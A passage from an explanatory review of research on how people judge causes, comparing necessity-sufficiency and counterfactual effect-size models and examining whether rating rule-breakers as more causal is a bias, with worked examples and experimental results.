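The necessity-sufficiency model, which Icard and colleagues proposed, scores a candidate cause C by repeating a simple check. If C is absent from the imagined version, the check is whether its absence would have prevented the outcome, with the other events as they actually were. If C is present, the check is whether it brings about the outcome when the other events may vary. The score is the proportion of checks that C passes:

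score = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

The original formula does not include s. Icard and colleagues tested only whether the scores match people's ratings, not whether people sample alternatives in this way.

The counterfactual effect-size model, which Quillien and Lucas (2023) develop in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, replaces the two separate checks with a single measure of how much C influences the outcome across all the imagined versions. In simple cases, this measure is the correlation between C and the outcome, which is 1 if they always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated.

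### A worked example

Two programs download files at the same hour, and the server crashes. A rule bars Program A from downloading at that hour, while Program B downloads then every day. Let the priors be 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and let s be 0.

Suppose first that the server crashes only when both programs download. This happens in 9 per cent of the imagined versions (0.1 × 0.9). The correlation between an event C and the crash E is

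[P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E)] / √[P(C) × (1 − P(C)) × P(E) × (1 − P(E))]

For A, this is (0.09 − 0.1 × 0.09) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about 0.94. For B, it is (0.09 − 0.9 × 0.09) divided by the same root, or about 0.10. The server nearly always crashes when A downloads, but B usually downloads without a crash.

In the necessity-sufficiency model, both downloads have a necessity of 1, since the server would have stayed up if either one had not happened. A's download is sufficient only when B also downloads, which has a probability of 0.9, so A's score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B's download is sufficient only when A also downloads, which has a probability of 0.1, so B's score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

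If either download is enough to crash the server, the necessity of each falls to 0, because the other would have crashed it anyway, and the sufficiency of each rises to 1. Each download's score therefore equals its prior probability, 0.10 for A and 0.90 for B. The correlations also reverse.

| | Correlation, A | Correlation, B | Necessity-sufficiency score, A | Necessity-sufficiency score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
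| Both downloads needed | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Either download enough | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An older measure, which subtracts the probability of the outcome without the event from its probability with the event, ranks the two programs in the same way. When both downloads are needed, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1. But the score does not depend on the event's own prior probability, so A would score 0.9 even if the rule allowed it to download. In the experiments, people's ratings of an event did change with its normality. Icard and colleagues compared many such measures and found none that reproduced more than two of the three effects known before their study: abnormal inflation, superseding when both events are needed, and no superseding when either is enough. None of the measures they tabulated predicted deflation.

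### Which model fits better?

The two models disagree about the board game. The coin has a prior of 0.5. The chance of rolling more than 2 with two dice is 35 in 36, and the chance of rolling more than 11 is 1 in 36. With s at 0, the formulas give the coin these scores:

| What Alex needs | Necessity-sufficiency, easy roll | Necessity-sufficiency, hard roll | Correlation, easy roll | Correlation, hard roll |
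|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and the roll | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Heads or the roll | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

When Alex needed both the coin and the roll to win, Kominsky and colleagues found that participants rated the coin as less of a cause if the roll was hard. Both models predict this superseding. When either was enough, participants rated the coin the same whether the roll was easy or hard. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts this too, but the effect-size model predicts a large difference, which a higher s shrinks but doesn't remove. Morris and colleagues warn, however, that there is less research on cases where either event is enough.

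Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested what happens when two events both break norms. When both events are needed for the outcome, the necessity-sufficiency score simplifies to 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(other)), so the effect of one event's normality depends on the other's. In the server example, barring A lowers its prior from 0.9 to 0.1. If B downloads as usual, this raises A's score only from 0.91 to 0.99. If B is also doing something unusual, with a prior of 0.1, it raises A's score from 0.19 to 0.91. Gill and colleagues found the predicted interaction in a study with 1,000 people on moral norms and 3,000 on norms of proper functioning, which concern how things such as machines ought to work.

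This supports the necessity-sufficiency model but is not evidence against the effect-size model. When the parameter s is 0, barring A raises the correlation by about 0.26 if B is normal and 0.20 if B is unusual, which is the opposite of the predicted order. When s is 0.7, the increases are 0.25 and 0.38, which matches the prediction. The effect-size model is harder to refute because s can be chosen.

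The effect-size model predicts people's ratings better than the necessity-sufficiency model in the urn game described earlier, which takes two coloured balls to win. With s at 0, the correlations with winning are about 0.9 for the 50 per cent urn and 0.22 for each of the others. The necessity-sufficiency model gives about 0.05 to the 5 per cent urn and just under 0.5 to each of the others, since no single ball was necessary. Participants rated the 50 per cent urn highest and the other two about equally, as the correlations predict. Konuk and colleagues compared the models on ratings of single draws and pairs of draws. The effect-size model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.54, and the necessity-sufficiency model's at 0.24.

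So the evidence favours the effect-size model when probabilities vary over a wide range, and the necessity-sufficiency model when either of two events is enough to cause the outcome. Quillien co-developed the effect-size model and co-authored the urn study, but the study's data and code are public. In a more recent test, *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), participants judged a realistic situation with chains of causes that did not always produce their effects. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, performed as well as the leading models and also specifies the mental steps that produce a judgment.

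### Double prevention

Mike accidentally knocks a bottle in a crowded bar. Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter bumps into him, and the bottle falls and spills. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevented Jack from preventing the spill. If either Mike or Peter had not acted, the bottle would not have spilled, so the but-for test treats them alike. But people usually rate Mike as more of a cause. Process theorists have taken this as evidence for their view, since Mike touched the bottle and Peter did not.

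The sampling models allow another explanation. Peter's bump makes a difference only in versions where Jack would otherwise have caught the bottle, so if people seldom imagine Jack's attempt, they should give Peter little credit. For example, if Mike's knock has a prior of 0.9, Peter's bump has a prior of 0.1, and s is 0, the correlations with the spill depend on the prior of Jack's catch. When that prior is 0.9, the correlation is about 0.65 for Peter and 0.15 for Mike. When it is 0.1, the correlation is about 0.07 for Peter and 0.71 for Mike. Making the catch more normal should therefore shift credit from Mike to Peter.

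O'Neill, Henne and colleagues tested this with 626 people in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025). Each person rated either Mike or Peter from 0 to 1. When everyone behaved normally, the averages were 0.80 for Mike and 0.44 for Peter. In the other two versions, Peter pushed Jack on purpose. When Jack was a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, Mike averaged 0.69 and Peter 0.60. When Jack was slow and could barely reach it, Mike averaged 0.80 and Peter 0.53. The gap narrowed as predicted, but the versions differed in more than how normal the catch was. A slow man who can barely reach the bottle might have dropped it anyway, so participants could have rated Peter lower because they were less sure that he made a difference.

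A larger experiment with 2,086 people and five new stories partly avoids this problem. In one story, James does paperwork, which always makes him tired in the afternoon. He orders a coffee, but a barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaf. In one version he drinks coffee every day after lunch, and in the other he almost never does. He knows in both that coffee keeps him from getting tired, so the versions differ mainly in how usual his order is.

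When the order (or its equivalent in the other stories) was normal, people rated the double preventer, such as the barista, at 0.82 and the original cause, such as the paperwork, at 0.67. When the order was unusual, the ratings were 0.71 and 0.73. In the normal version, people strongly preferred the double preventer in four of the five stories, but the size of the shift between versions varied by story. In one story, people strongly preferred the double preventer even in the unusual version.

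This is hard for a process theory to explain, because James didn't drink ordinary coffee in either version. How normal the coffee was could affect the ratings only if people considered what would have happened if he had drunk it. The effect-size model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the 20 average ratings, and the necessity-sufficiency model's at 0.84. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they estimated separate priors for each story from the ratings themselves, which probably makes both models look better than they are. They consider the difference between the models too small to show which is right.

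In earlier work by Henne and O'Neill, people agreed more readily that the spill depended on Mike than on Peter, and this difference partly explained their ratings. Prompting people to think about what would have happened without Peter reduced their preference for Mike as the cause.

### When several events form one cause

People often name more than one cause, as in "the dryness of the season and the strength of the wind" caused a fire to spread. Konuk and colleagues asked whether people judge such a plural cause as a unit or by combining their judgments of its parts. In the urn game, participants rated the 5 and 95 per cent urns about equally on their own. But they rated the 95 per cent urn paired with the 50 per cent urn higher than the 5 per cent urn paired with the 50 per cent urn, although averaging would have given both pairs about the same rating.

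Both models predict this when they treat the pair as a single event that happens only if both balls are coloured. With s at 0, that event's correlation with winning is about 0.95 for the 50 and 95 per cent pair, because most wins come from those two urns, and 0.16 for the 5 and 50 per cent pair. For pairs alone, people's average ratings correlated at 0.83 with the effect-size model's predictions and at 0.80 with the necessity-sufficiency model's. They correlated at −0.65 with the average of the two balls' individual ratings, so pairs whose balls were rated higher individually tended to be rated lower as pairs.

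A second experiment, with 311 people, used four urns. Urns A and B held purple balls among white ones, and the chance of drawing purple was 70 per cent from A and 10 per cent from B. Urns C and D held yellow balls, and the chance of drawing yellow was 20 per cent from C and 90 per cent from D. A player won by drawing two purple balls or two yellow balls.

In one round the player drew all four coloured balls. Participants gave slightly more credit to the rare draws, from B and C, than to the common ones. The effect-size model predicts this because the draw from A is usually purple, so the draw from B usually determines whether the purple pair is complete. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts the opposite because no single draw was necessary, so each draw's score depends on sufficiency, which the model weights more heavily for more common draws. For this round, the effect-size model's predictions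 correlated with the ratings at 0.45 and the necessity-sufficiency model's at −0.18.

Neither model fully predicted how people rated pairs. If people had combined their ratings of single draws, they would have rated the pair of B and C highest. Instead, on a scale from 1 to 9, they gave pairs of the same colour an average of 7.02 and mixed pairs 4.90, which is lower than the models predict. Perhaps people think of the purple pair and the yellow pair as two separate ways to win and judge each draw by what it adds to its own pair. A simpler possibility is that balls of the same colour look as if they belong together.

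Participants did not always rate a longer list of causes higher. In another round the player drew coloured balls from A, B and D, but D contributed nothing to the win because C came up white. Of the 311 participants, 260 gave the pair of A and B the highest possible rating, and adding D to any explanation lowered its rating.

### Explaining a loss

The models did worst when the player lost. In one round, all four balls were white. One white ball from either purple urn was enough to rule out a purple win, and one from either yellow urn was enough to rule out a yellow win. White balls were common from urns B and C and rare from A and D, so deflation predicts more credit for B and C, but participants gave more to A and D. They also rated groups of three white balls above pairs (7.37 against 6.25), although two white balls, one from each colour of urn, were enough to make the player lose. The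 effect-size model's predictions correlated with the ratings at −0.38 and the necessity-sufficiency model's at −0.42.

Konuk and colleagues suggest that people explain a loss as if losing required all four balls to be white. They base this on how people interpret plurals. "The boys did their homework" means that all of them did, but "The boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did, even though one boy not doing his would make the first sentence false. In the same way, people who know that winning takes two purple balls may treat losing as drawing no purple balls. They may still understand the rules and recognise a loss correctly, but credit each white ball as if the loss had needed it.

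To test the idea, the researchers added a number, w, for how often an imagined loss follows this stricter rule. The best value was 0.77 for both models. With w added, the correlations for the all-white round rose to 0.82 for the effect-size model and 0.87 for the necessity-sufficiency model. In another losing round, with one coloured ball, they rose from 0.34 to 0.94 and from 0.52 to 0.99, respectively. Across all four rounds, after a penalty for extra adjustable numbers, only the effect-size model with w did better than a formula that gave every question the same rating.

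The explanation is tentative. Konuk and colleagues included the losing rounds for exploration, did not preregister the study, and chose w to fit the ratings it was meant to explain. They cite an earlier billiard-ball study by Gerstenberg and Icard that gives some independent support. When neither of two events happened, ordinary logic predicted people's explanations well if either event would have been enough for the outcome, but not if both were needed.

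## Is it a bias to see a rule-breaker as more of a cause?

The sampling models predict when people will rate a forbidden event as more of a cause, but they don't show whether those ratings are mistaken. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes an accident in which Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out and startles her, she steps into his path, and they collide. Asked for the cause, most people name the cat. If the story adds that a rule bans rollerblading on the footpath, most people name Mark, although everyone moves exactly as before. Psychologists and philosophers have offered three main explanations of this change, and it is a mistake under only one of them.

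### Three explanations

Hitchcock, Knobe, Kominsky and Phillips hold that a broken rule brings to mind the alternative in which the person kept it. People who know about the ban think of Mark staying off the footpath, see that he and Lauren would not have collided, and rate him as more of a cause. On this alternatives explanation, the norm effect is ordinary causal reasoning, and it may even be useful. Hitchcock and Knobe argue in *Cause and Norm* that our concept of an actual cause picks out good targets for intervention. A town that wants fewer collisions can enforce a ban on rollerblading more easily than it can control cats. The explanation predicts a norm effect even when a machine fails and nobody is at fault, but no effect when keeping the rule would have changed nothing.

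The responsibility explanation is that people hear "Mark caused the accident" as something close to "Mark is responsible for the accident". Samland and Waldmann think this happens because the word "cause" is ambiguous, so people sometimes take the question to be about what brought the accident about and sometimes about who should be held accountable for it. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose think the ordinary concept of causation is itself partly normative, so people who rate the rule-breaker higher are applying it correctly. Both views predict that ratings will depend on anything that affects a person's responsibility, such as what he knew. Sytsma adds that features that don't affect it, such as a person's race or a rule unrelated to the harm, should make no difference.

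The blame explanation treats the effect as a bias. According to the psychologist Alicke, people who disapprove of what someone did want to blame him and exaggerate his causal role to justify doing so. Güver and Kneer defend a version of this view, and so does Rose. The blame explanation predicts that anything that makes people want to blame someone can lead them to rate him as more of a cause, even if it has nothing to do with the harm.

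Alicke's early evidence shows how hard it is to separate blame from responsibility. In his 1992 experiment, a speeding driver collided with another car. Some participants read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Participants rated the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause, although his reason for speeding did not alter the crash. Sytsma repeated the study and found that participants also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver. A bad driver is more responsible for a crash than a good one, so the ratings might have been reasonable.

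### People who break a rule without knowing it

Samland and Waldmann argued that if breaking a rule makes someone seem more of a cause by bringing an alternative to mind, it should do so whether or not the person knew about the rule. But their participants rated an agent who unknowingly broke a rule as no more of a cause than one who kept it, as Kirfel and Phillips recount in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* (2023). The responsibility explanation predicts this, because not knowing about a rule often excuses breaking it.

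Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools*, defended the alternatives explanation. They asked people how relevant it was to consider what the agent could have done differently. People found this less relevant when the agent did not know the rule, and their answers predicted the differences in causal ratings. Kominsky and Phillips suggest that people judge how normal an action is in light of what the agent knew, so breaking a rule unknowingly does not seem abnormal. Sytsma objects that moral evaluation may determine which alternatives people consider. A participant who says it is relevant to ask what the professor "could have done differently" may just be criticising him.

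Kirfel and Phillips then tested the effect of ignorance on a much larger scale. They took 29 effects of norm-breaking from 12 earlier studies, only some of which were about causation. In one story, a captain in a storm throws cargo overboard to save his ship. People readily agree that the storm forced him to do it when the cargo is his wife's art collection, but much less readily when he knows that people are hiding in it. Kirfel and Phillips added a version in which he doesn't know about the people, and added similar versions of the other stories. Each of 2,780 participants read one story in which the agent kept the norm, one in which he broke it knowingly and one in which he broke it unknowingly.

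Kirfel and Phillips measured the results in effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Breaking a norm knowingly changed people's judgments by 1.25 on average, and breaking it unknowingly changed them by 0.44. The effect on how relevant people found it to consider a different action was 1.12 for knowing violations and 0.36 for unknowing ones. Ignorance weakened the effect on judgments of causation, freedom, happiness and intention, but did not remove it. They infer that all these judgments share a mechanism.

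Of the 29 original effects, 18 reappeared, and the averages cover only those 18. Selecting effects that came out clearly tends to inflate the first average more than the second, so the true difference is probably somewhat smaller. Kirfel and Phillips had also changed many of the stories to include an ignorant agent, which may explain why some effects did not reappear.

The blame explanation is consistent with this result, since people blame an ignorant agent less. But Alicke's theory says that an early wish to blame distorts how people see everything else, so they should play down the agent's ignorance. In these experiments they gave it a great deal of weight. The blame explanation would therefore have to assume that people work out what the agent knew before they wish to blame, which makes the wish look less like a reflex.

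### When breaking a rule lowers the rating

Abnormal deflation is also hard to explain by blame. Someone who wanted to blame Billy for entering the room against orders would have no motive to rate him as less of a cause when either person alone could set off the motion detector. The responsibility explanation has the same problem, since disobeying doesn't seem to make him less responsible. Icard and colleagues take deflation as evidence that people attend to how the outcome depended on him.

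The replication weakens this argument, however. Kirfel and Phillips tested nine causal effects and replicated five, including the one in the pen story. The other eight came from four stories, each with a version in which both events were needed and a version in which either was enough. Breaking the norm had the expected effect in three of the four stories when both events were needed, but in only one when either was enough. Kirfel and Phillips warn that their study may have been too small to detect weaker effects, and deflation was also the weaker effect in Icard and colleagues' experiments.

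### Tools that break

If a technician uses a drill that he was told to leave alone, and the wall collapses, people may rate him as more of a cause because he disobeyed. If they are simply imagining the wall without the drilling, they should rate the drill as more of a cause too. But the studies that *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* aims to reinterpret found that moral violations changed ratings of people and not of the objects they used. Some researchers concluded that people judge accountability when asked about a person but not when asked about an object.

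Kominsky and Phillips replied that those studies had tested the wrong kind of norm for objects. Nobody forbids a drill to do anything, but a drill that malfunctions violates a norm of proper functioning. They found that people's causal ratings of an object depended strongly on whether it had malfunctioned. Causal ratings also shifted in the same way when they made alternatives seem more or less relevant by non-moral means.

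This is good evidence against the claim that the norm effect is only a matter of blame, since few people want to punish a drill. It is also a difficulty for Samland and Waldmann's view, because a drill can't be accountable the way a person can. Defenders of Sytsma's view have replied that people tend to see agency in nature and in objects, and so apply the same normative concept to them. English speakers do say that a faulty valve was responsible for a leak. But if "responsible" can mean this much, calling the concept of causation normative no longer implies much about morality, and the responsibility explanation becomes harder to tell apart from the alternatives explanation. One practical difference between malfunctions and moral violations is that a malfunction is often a sign that someone built or maintained the object badly.

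### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

Güver and Kneer looked for a violation that could make people disapprove of someone without making him more responsible for the harm. They based their first story on a real criminal case. At a music festival, Lauren launches coloured powder over the crowd, and neither she nor the crowd knows that it can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette, ignites and injures several people. The story had four versions:

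- No rule: the story does not say whether smoking is allowed.
- Relevant rule: the festival forbids smoking.
- Irrelevant rule: the festival forbids going topless, and Mark comes in his underwear.
- Silly rule: the organisers want to break a world record by having everyone wear a green cap. Mark agrees to wear one and then doesn't.

Participants rated "Mark caused the injuries" from 1 to 7, and also rated how much Mark knew, what he wanted and how much he was to blame. The analysis included 195 of the 305 people recruited, each of whom had read one version. A second story came from an old German court case. Mark leaves bags of rubbish outside his building, sparks from workers cutting concrete set them alight, and the fire injures several tenants. In the relevant version, the city forbids storing things near entrances. In the irrelevant version, the city requires blue bags and he uses grey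 ones that are otherwise identical. In the silly version, many of the tenants are sailors, and the building requires everyone to tie their bags with a special sailor's knot, which Mark does not do.

Güver and Kneer then showed new participants the no-rule version and one of the other versions on the same page. The table shows how much each kind of rule changed Mark's causal rating compared with no rule.

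| | Festival, one version each | Festival, side by side | Rubbish bags, one version each | Rubbish bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant rule | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Irrelevant rule | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly rule | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Tying the wrong knot had a large effect on how far people thought Mark had caused a fire when they read a single version, but the effect nearly disappeared when they could compare the two versions. The two designs calculate effect sizes differently, so the share of people who gave both men the same causal rating is easier to interpret. It was more than 70 per cent for the irrelevant festival rule and more than 80 per cent for the silly one, but only about a third for the rule against smoking. For the rubbish bags, the shares were 74, 78 and 42 per cent respectively.

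Side-by-side questions have a weakness because participants can see what the researchers changed and may try to look consistent. But if consistency were the whole explanation, the rule against smoking should also have stopped mattering. It seems more likely that most people think a knot should not count once they notice that it is the only difference. This is strong evidence of bias because the standard comes from the participants, not from a philosopher.

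The result for relevant rules, however, is a problem for the blame explanation, as Güver and Kneer acknowledge. About two-thirds of participants who compared the festival stories still rated the two smokers differently. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases may be "sticky", and mention Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people keep preferring different options when the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost, even after seeing that their choices conflict. This is possible, but if an effect that disappears on reflection shows bias, and an effect that survives reflection shows a stubborn bias, then no result of the side-by-side test could count against the theory.

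### Could Mark have foreseen it?

A defender of the responsibility explanation could say that a man who ignores rules is probably careless and should have seen the accident coming. Participants in the festival and rubbish-bag experiments did not think Mark knew about the harm or wanted it, whichever irrelevant or silly rule he had broken. But it is odd to ask whether someone knew about or wanted an accident, so Güver and Kneer ran two more experiments, in which people rated whether he could reasonably have foreseen the injuries. Some answered before learning that anyone had been hurt, and others afterwards.

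The first experiment used the rubbish bags again, with 960 participants. The second had 680 participants and a new story. Mark is shooting at an outdoor range when a wild boar frightens Lauren, a hiker nearby, who rolls down a hill into the path of his bullet. In the relevant version, the range is closed. In the irrelevant version, shooters must wear protective gloves and glasses, and Mark wears neither. In the silly version, food and drink are banned at the range, and he sneaks in crisps and a soft drink.

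Among people who judged foreseeability before learning the outcome, the irrelevant and silly rules made almost no difference to how foreseeable the accident seemed (effects between 0.03 and 0.14). Yet the same people later rated Mark as more of a cause when he broke these rules (effects between 0.57 and 0.81), so carelessness that people could see in advance can't explain the higher causal ratings. Relevant rules made the accident seem more foreseeable (0.79 for the rubbish bags and 0.50 for the range), but their effects on causal ratings were larger (1.25 and 1.67).

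People who answered after learning the outcome thought that a man who had broken an irrelevant or silly rule could have foreseen the injuries slightly better than a man who had broken none. Güver and Kneer attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. But hindsight bias should also affect judgments of the man who broke no rule, so it doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps participants who had already decided that the man was to blame adjusted their view of what he could have foreseen. This evidence is weak, because the test for whether the rules mattered more after the outcome than before it narrowly missed significance in one experiment and clearly missed it in the other.

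Güver and Kneer also found that once they took blame ratings into account, rules no longer had a detectable effect on causal ratings. The blame explanation predicts this, but the result doesn't show which judgment came first. The same people gave both ratings moments apart, and the analysis would look similar if a higher causal rating had made them blame Mark more.

### Can the alternatives explanation cope with silly rules?

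If Mark had tied the correct knot, the sparks would still have set fire to his rubbish, so imagining that he kept the rule should not lead people to rate him as more of a cause. Güver and Kneer call their evidence against the alternatives explanation preliminary because they did not ask participants whether keeping the rule would have made the harm less likely.

There are at least two ways to defend the explanation. One is that people can imagine more than one way of keeping a rule. A man without gloves at a range that requires them could put some on, or he could put down his gun. If participants imagined him putting down his gun, the rule did make a difference to Lauren's injury. This can't explain the crisps, though, because he could have left them at home and gone on shooting.

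The other defence is that one fault may make the whole action seem abnormal. A badly tied bag shouldn't be there in that state, so people may imagine the pavement without it, and then there is no fire. The formulas in the sampling models allow this, because they contain a single number for how normal an event is and don't specify which features of the event should affect it. But a person who reasons this way is choosing which alternative to consider because of an irrelevant fault. People could judge causes entirely by imagining alternatives and still be biased, so evidence for the alternatives explanation doesn't show whether the norm effect is sound.

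The difference matters in court. In a 1942 British case, Lord Wright said that causation should be understood as "the man in the street" would understand it, and *Burrage* also relied on the common understanding. Güver and Kneer fear that jurors who consult their ordinary sense of causation will hold unrelated faults against defendants. Their experiments show this tendency in people who read a short story and answered alone, but don't show whether it persists at trial, where a lawyer can point out that the knot had nothing to do with the fire. All the participants were in the United States, and Güver and Kneer used only three stories.

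### Habits of the person and habits of the group

An action can be unusual because people in general seldom do it, or because this person seldom does. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose varied these separately in versions of the pen story. On the alternatives explanation, a professor who takes a pen for the first time should get a higher causal rating than one who takes pens every week, because it is easier to imagine him not doing it. On the responsibility explanation, the professor who takes pens every week is, if anything, more responsible. His colleagues' usual behavior should hardly matter on this explanation, since it doesn't change his own part in the shortage.

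Their results favoured the responsibility explanation. The habits of professors in general made no reliable difference to how people rated Smith, while his own habits did, and in the opposite direction from a broken rule. When Sytsma later asked whether Smith was "responsible for the problem" instead of whether he "caused the problem", the pattern was much the same. We would expect this if people treat the two words as near-synonyms, but also if they first work out who caused a problem and then use the answer to decide who is responsible.

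Other evidence about unusual events fits the responsibility explanation less well. Participants rated a coin as less of a cause of a win when the win also depended on an unlikely dice roll, and a ball drawn from an urn can't be responsible for anything. Sytsma's side says that when part of a machine behaves unusually, people may think it is not working as designed. But fair dice are working properly when they come up 12. Kirfel and Phillips also cite experiments on human agents by Kirfel and Lagnado, in which an unlikely action raised a person's causal rating only if the person knew that the action would lead to the outcome.

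Habit may therefore affect causal ratings in two opposite ways. When an action is unusual for a person, people more easily imagine that person not doing it, which raises the rating. But a regular offender seems more accountable than a first-time one, which raises the rating for habitual actions. Which effect is stronger could depend on whether the story is about a nuisance that somebody keeps causing.

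### "Caused" and "took"

Nearly all of these experiments used the verb "cause", but Schwenkler and Sievers point out in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm* that people mostly talk about causation with more specific verbs, such as "push", "burn", "cut" and "kill". In a large collection of American English, "cause" ranks only 135th among verbs. Sytsma and three colleagues' analysis of real texts suggested that people use "cause" most often to hold somebody responsible for something bad, and that they do not usually use "create", "produce" or "lead to" this way.

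Schwenkler and Sievers reasoned that if norms affect how people think about causation in general, they should also affect judgments that use other causal verbs. They rewrote the pen story to leave out who had taken a pen. Professor Smith and an assistant each go to the receptionist's office to look for a pen, and later there are none left. Participants had to infer both what Smith did and whether he caused the problem. Smith was allowed to take the receptionist's pens in one version but not in the other.

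| | Smith was allowed | Smith was not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "Professor Smith caused the problem" | 3.70 | 5.32 |
| "Professor Smith took a pen from the receptionist's desk" | 5.97 | 5.82 |

The rule changed the answers about causing but not the answers about taking. The sample was small, with 71 people left after the researchers excluded 55 of the 126 they recruited for failing a comprehension check. In their further experiments with other verbs, the norm effect often did not appear, though it did when the verb itself was negative. They conclude that the effect occurs mainly in statements that assign responsibility, and that earlier studies had presented it as a fact about causal thinking in general.

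The verb "took" doesn't count against the alternatives explanation. According to that explanation, norms matter when people have to choose between several events that an outcome depended on. Whether there was a problem depended on what both Smith and the assistant did, but whether Smith took a pen didn't depend on the assistant, so people judging who took a pen have no such choice to make. Schwenkler and Sievers concede this and say they designed two later experiments to address it.

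The verbs also differ in how directly they connect a person to a result. Schwenkler and Sievers describe work by Wolff in which people said a girl "broke" a vase when she threw a ball at it, but preferred to say she "caused the vase to break" when the ball bounced off her foot first. Someone who says "caused" instead of a more specific verb may already be thinking about a chain of events with several possible causes, which is where we would expect norms to have the most influence.

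### Explanations and results

The table sets the three explanations against the main results.

| Result | Alternatives | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the rule weakens the effect | Fits if people judge an action by what the agent knew | Predicted | Fits if ignorance removes the wish to blame |
| Breaking a rule lowers the rating when either event is enough (weakly replicated) | Predicted | Not explained | Not explained |
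| Malfunctioning objects get higher ratings | Predicted | Fits if people treat objects as answerable | Not explained |
| Irrelevant and silly rules raise ratings | Fits only if one fault makes the whole action seem abnormal | Fits only if "cause" is ambiguous | Predicted |
| Relevant rules still matter side by side | Predicted | Predicted | Fits only if the bias survives reflection |
| A person's own habits matter and the group's do not | Not explained | Predicted | No clear prediction |
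| "Caused" changes with the rule and "took" does not | Fits, since only the problem depended on both people | Predicted | No clear prediction |

The alternatives explanation can't account for Sytsma, Livengood and Rose's finding about habits without also explaining what people expect from a repeat offender. It can account for the findings on silly rules only if people sometimes imagine the wrong alternative. Sytsma's version of the responsibility explanation can't account for those findings, because on that version people apply the concept correctly. Samland and Waldmann's version can, because people may hold someone accountable for bad reasons, but it doesn't explain why so many participants would read one question in two senses when the two stories are on the same page. Neither version naturally accounts for the findings on coins and dice.

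The blame explanation can't account for results in which there is nobody to blame. A wish to blame Mark for the wrong knot may well have raised his rating, but such a wish couldn't have raised the rating of a faulty tool or lowered that of a coin. Both explanations could therefore be true. People could use alternatives to judge causes in general, and disapproval could also affect their judgment when the candidate is a person who has behaved badly.

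On that view, whether the norm effect is a bias depends on the rule. If the rule exists to prevent the kind of harm that followed, as the smoking ban might, most people who compare the cases still think the violation matters, and Hitchcock and Knobe have given a reason why it should. If the rule is about caps or knots, most people stop rating the rule-breaker as more of a cause once they see the comparison.

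## How do people judge failures to act and harm done through others?

Most of the people in the stories so far brought about the result themselves, for example by taking a pen or firing a gun. But harm can also follow when someone fails to act, or when one person gets another to act. The but-for test counts far too many people as causes of what follows from a failure to act, and it can't explain why people see the person who carries out a killing as more of a cause than the person who ordered it.

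### Everyone who didn't water the flowers

People blame the gardener for letting the flowers die, not the Queen or anyone else who also didn't water them. Explaining why is the selection problem for omissions, or failures to act. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, defend the philosopher Sarah McGrath's answer that an omission causes a result only if the missing act would normally have prevented it, where "normally" covers both kinds of norm. The gardener's failure is therefore a cause because the gardener had a duty to water the flowers, while the Queen's is not because nobody expected her to do so.

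The account goes further than the norm effect, because it implies that people will deny that an omission was a cause at all if it broke no norm, rather than just give it a lower rating. To test this, the researchers invented a game called Bash Ball, in which Runners try to reach the other team's zone while Bashers try to hit them with balls. Zach, a Basher, doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where the opposing Basher is, and the opponent knocks Harmon out. When the rules let Bashers talk to Runners, 72 per cent of participants said Zach's silence caused Harmon to go out, compared with 24 per cent when the rules forbade it.

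In a second story, a machine breaks down because nobody oiled it. When oiling it was Janet's job alone, 96 per cent of participants said her failure caused the breakdown, and 21 per cent said the same of her colleague Kate's failure. When Kate was the backup, 92 per cent said her failure caused the breakdown, and 95 per cent still said Janet's did. People can therefore judge that two omissions caused the same breakdown, as long as both broke a norm.

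Participants might have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, so a further experiment disguised the question as a memory test. The analysis included 136 people, who read a longer version of the machine story in which one sentence said that Kate's not putting in oil "allowed" the machine to break down. Later they had to fill in the missing verb. Seventy-one per cent of those who had read that Kate was the backup wrongly remembered "caused", against 48 per cent of those who had read that she had no such duty. People trying to remember a word have little reason to please the researchers. But if "cause" is partly a word for holding people accountable, as Sytsma and others believe, Kate's duty could have brought it to mind.

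The norm-based answer describes what most people say, but a minority disagree. *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, by Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues, describes a collision between Greta, who had a green light, and Rachel, who had a red one. The researchers asked 587 people whether one driver's conduct was "one of the causes". Average agreement was 5.96 out of 7 for Rachel and 3.30 for Greta, and telling people beforehand that the collision had many causes made no reliable difference. Yet about 38 per cent agreed at least slightly that Greta's conduct was a cause. In a later version, a physics student remarks that, in terms of the physics, Greta's driving into the intersection was a cause too, and average agreement for Greta was 4.62. Some people will evidently accept a blameless driver as a cause when it is clear that nobody is accusing her.

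### Actions and failures to act

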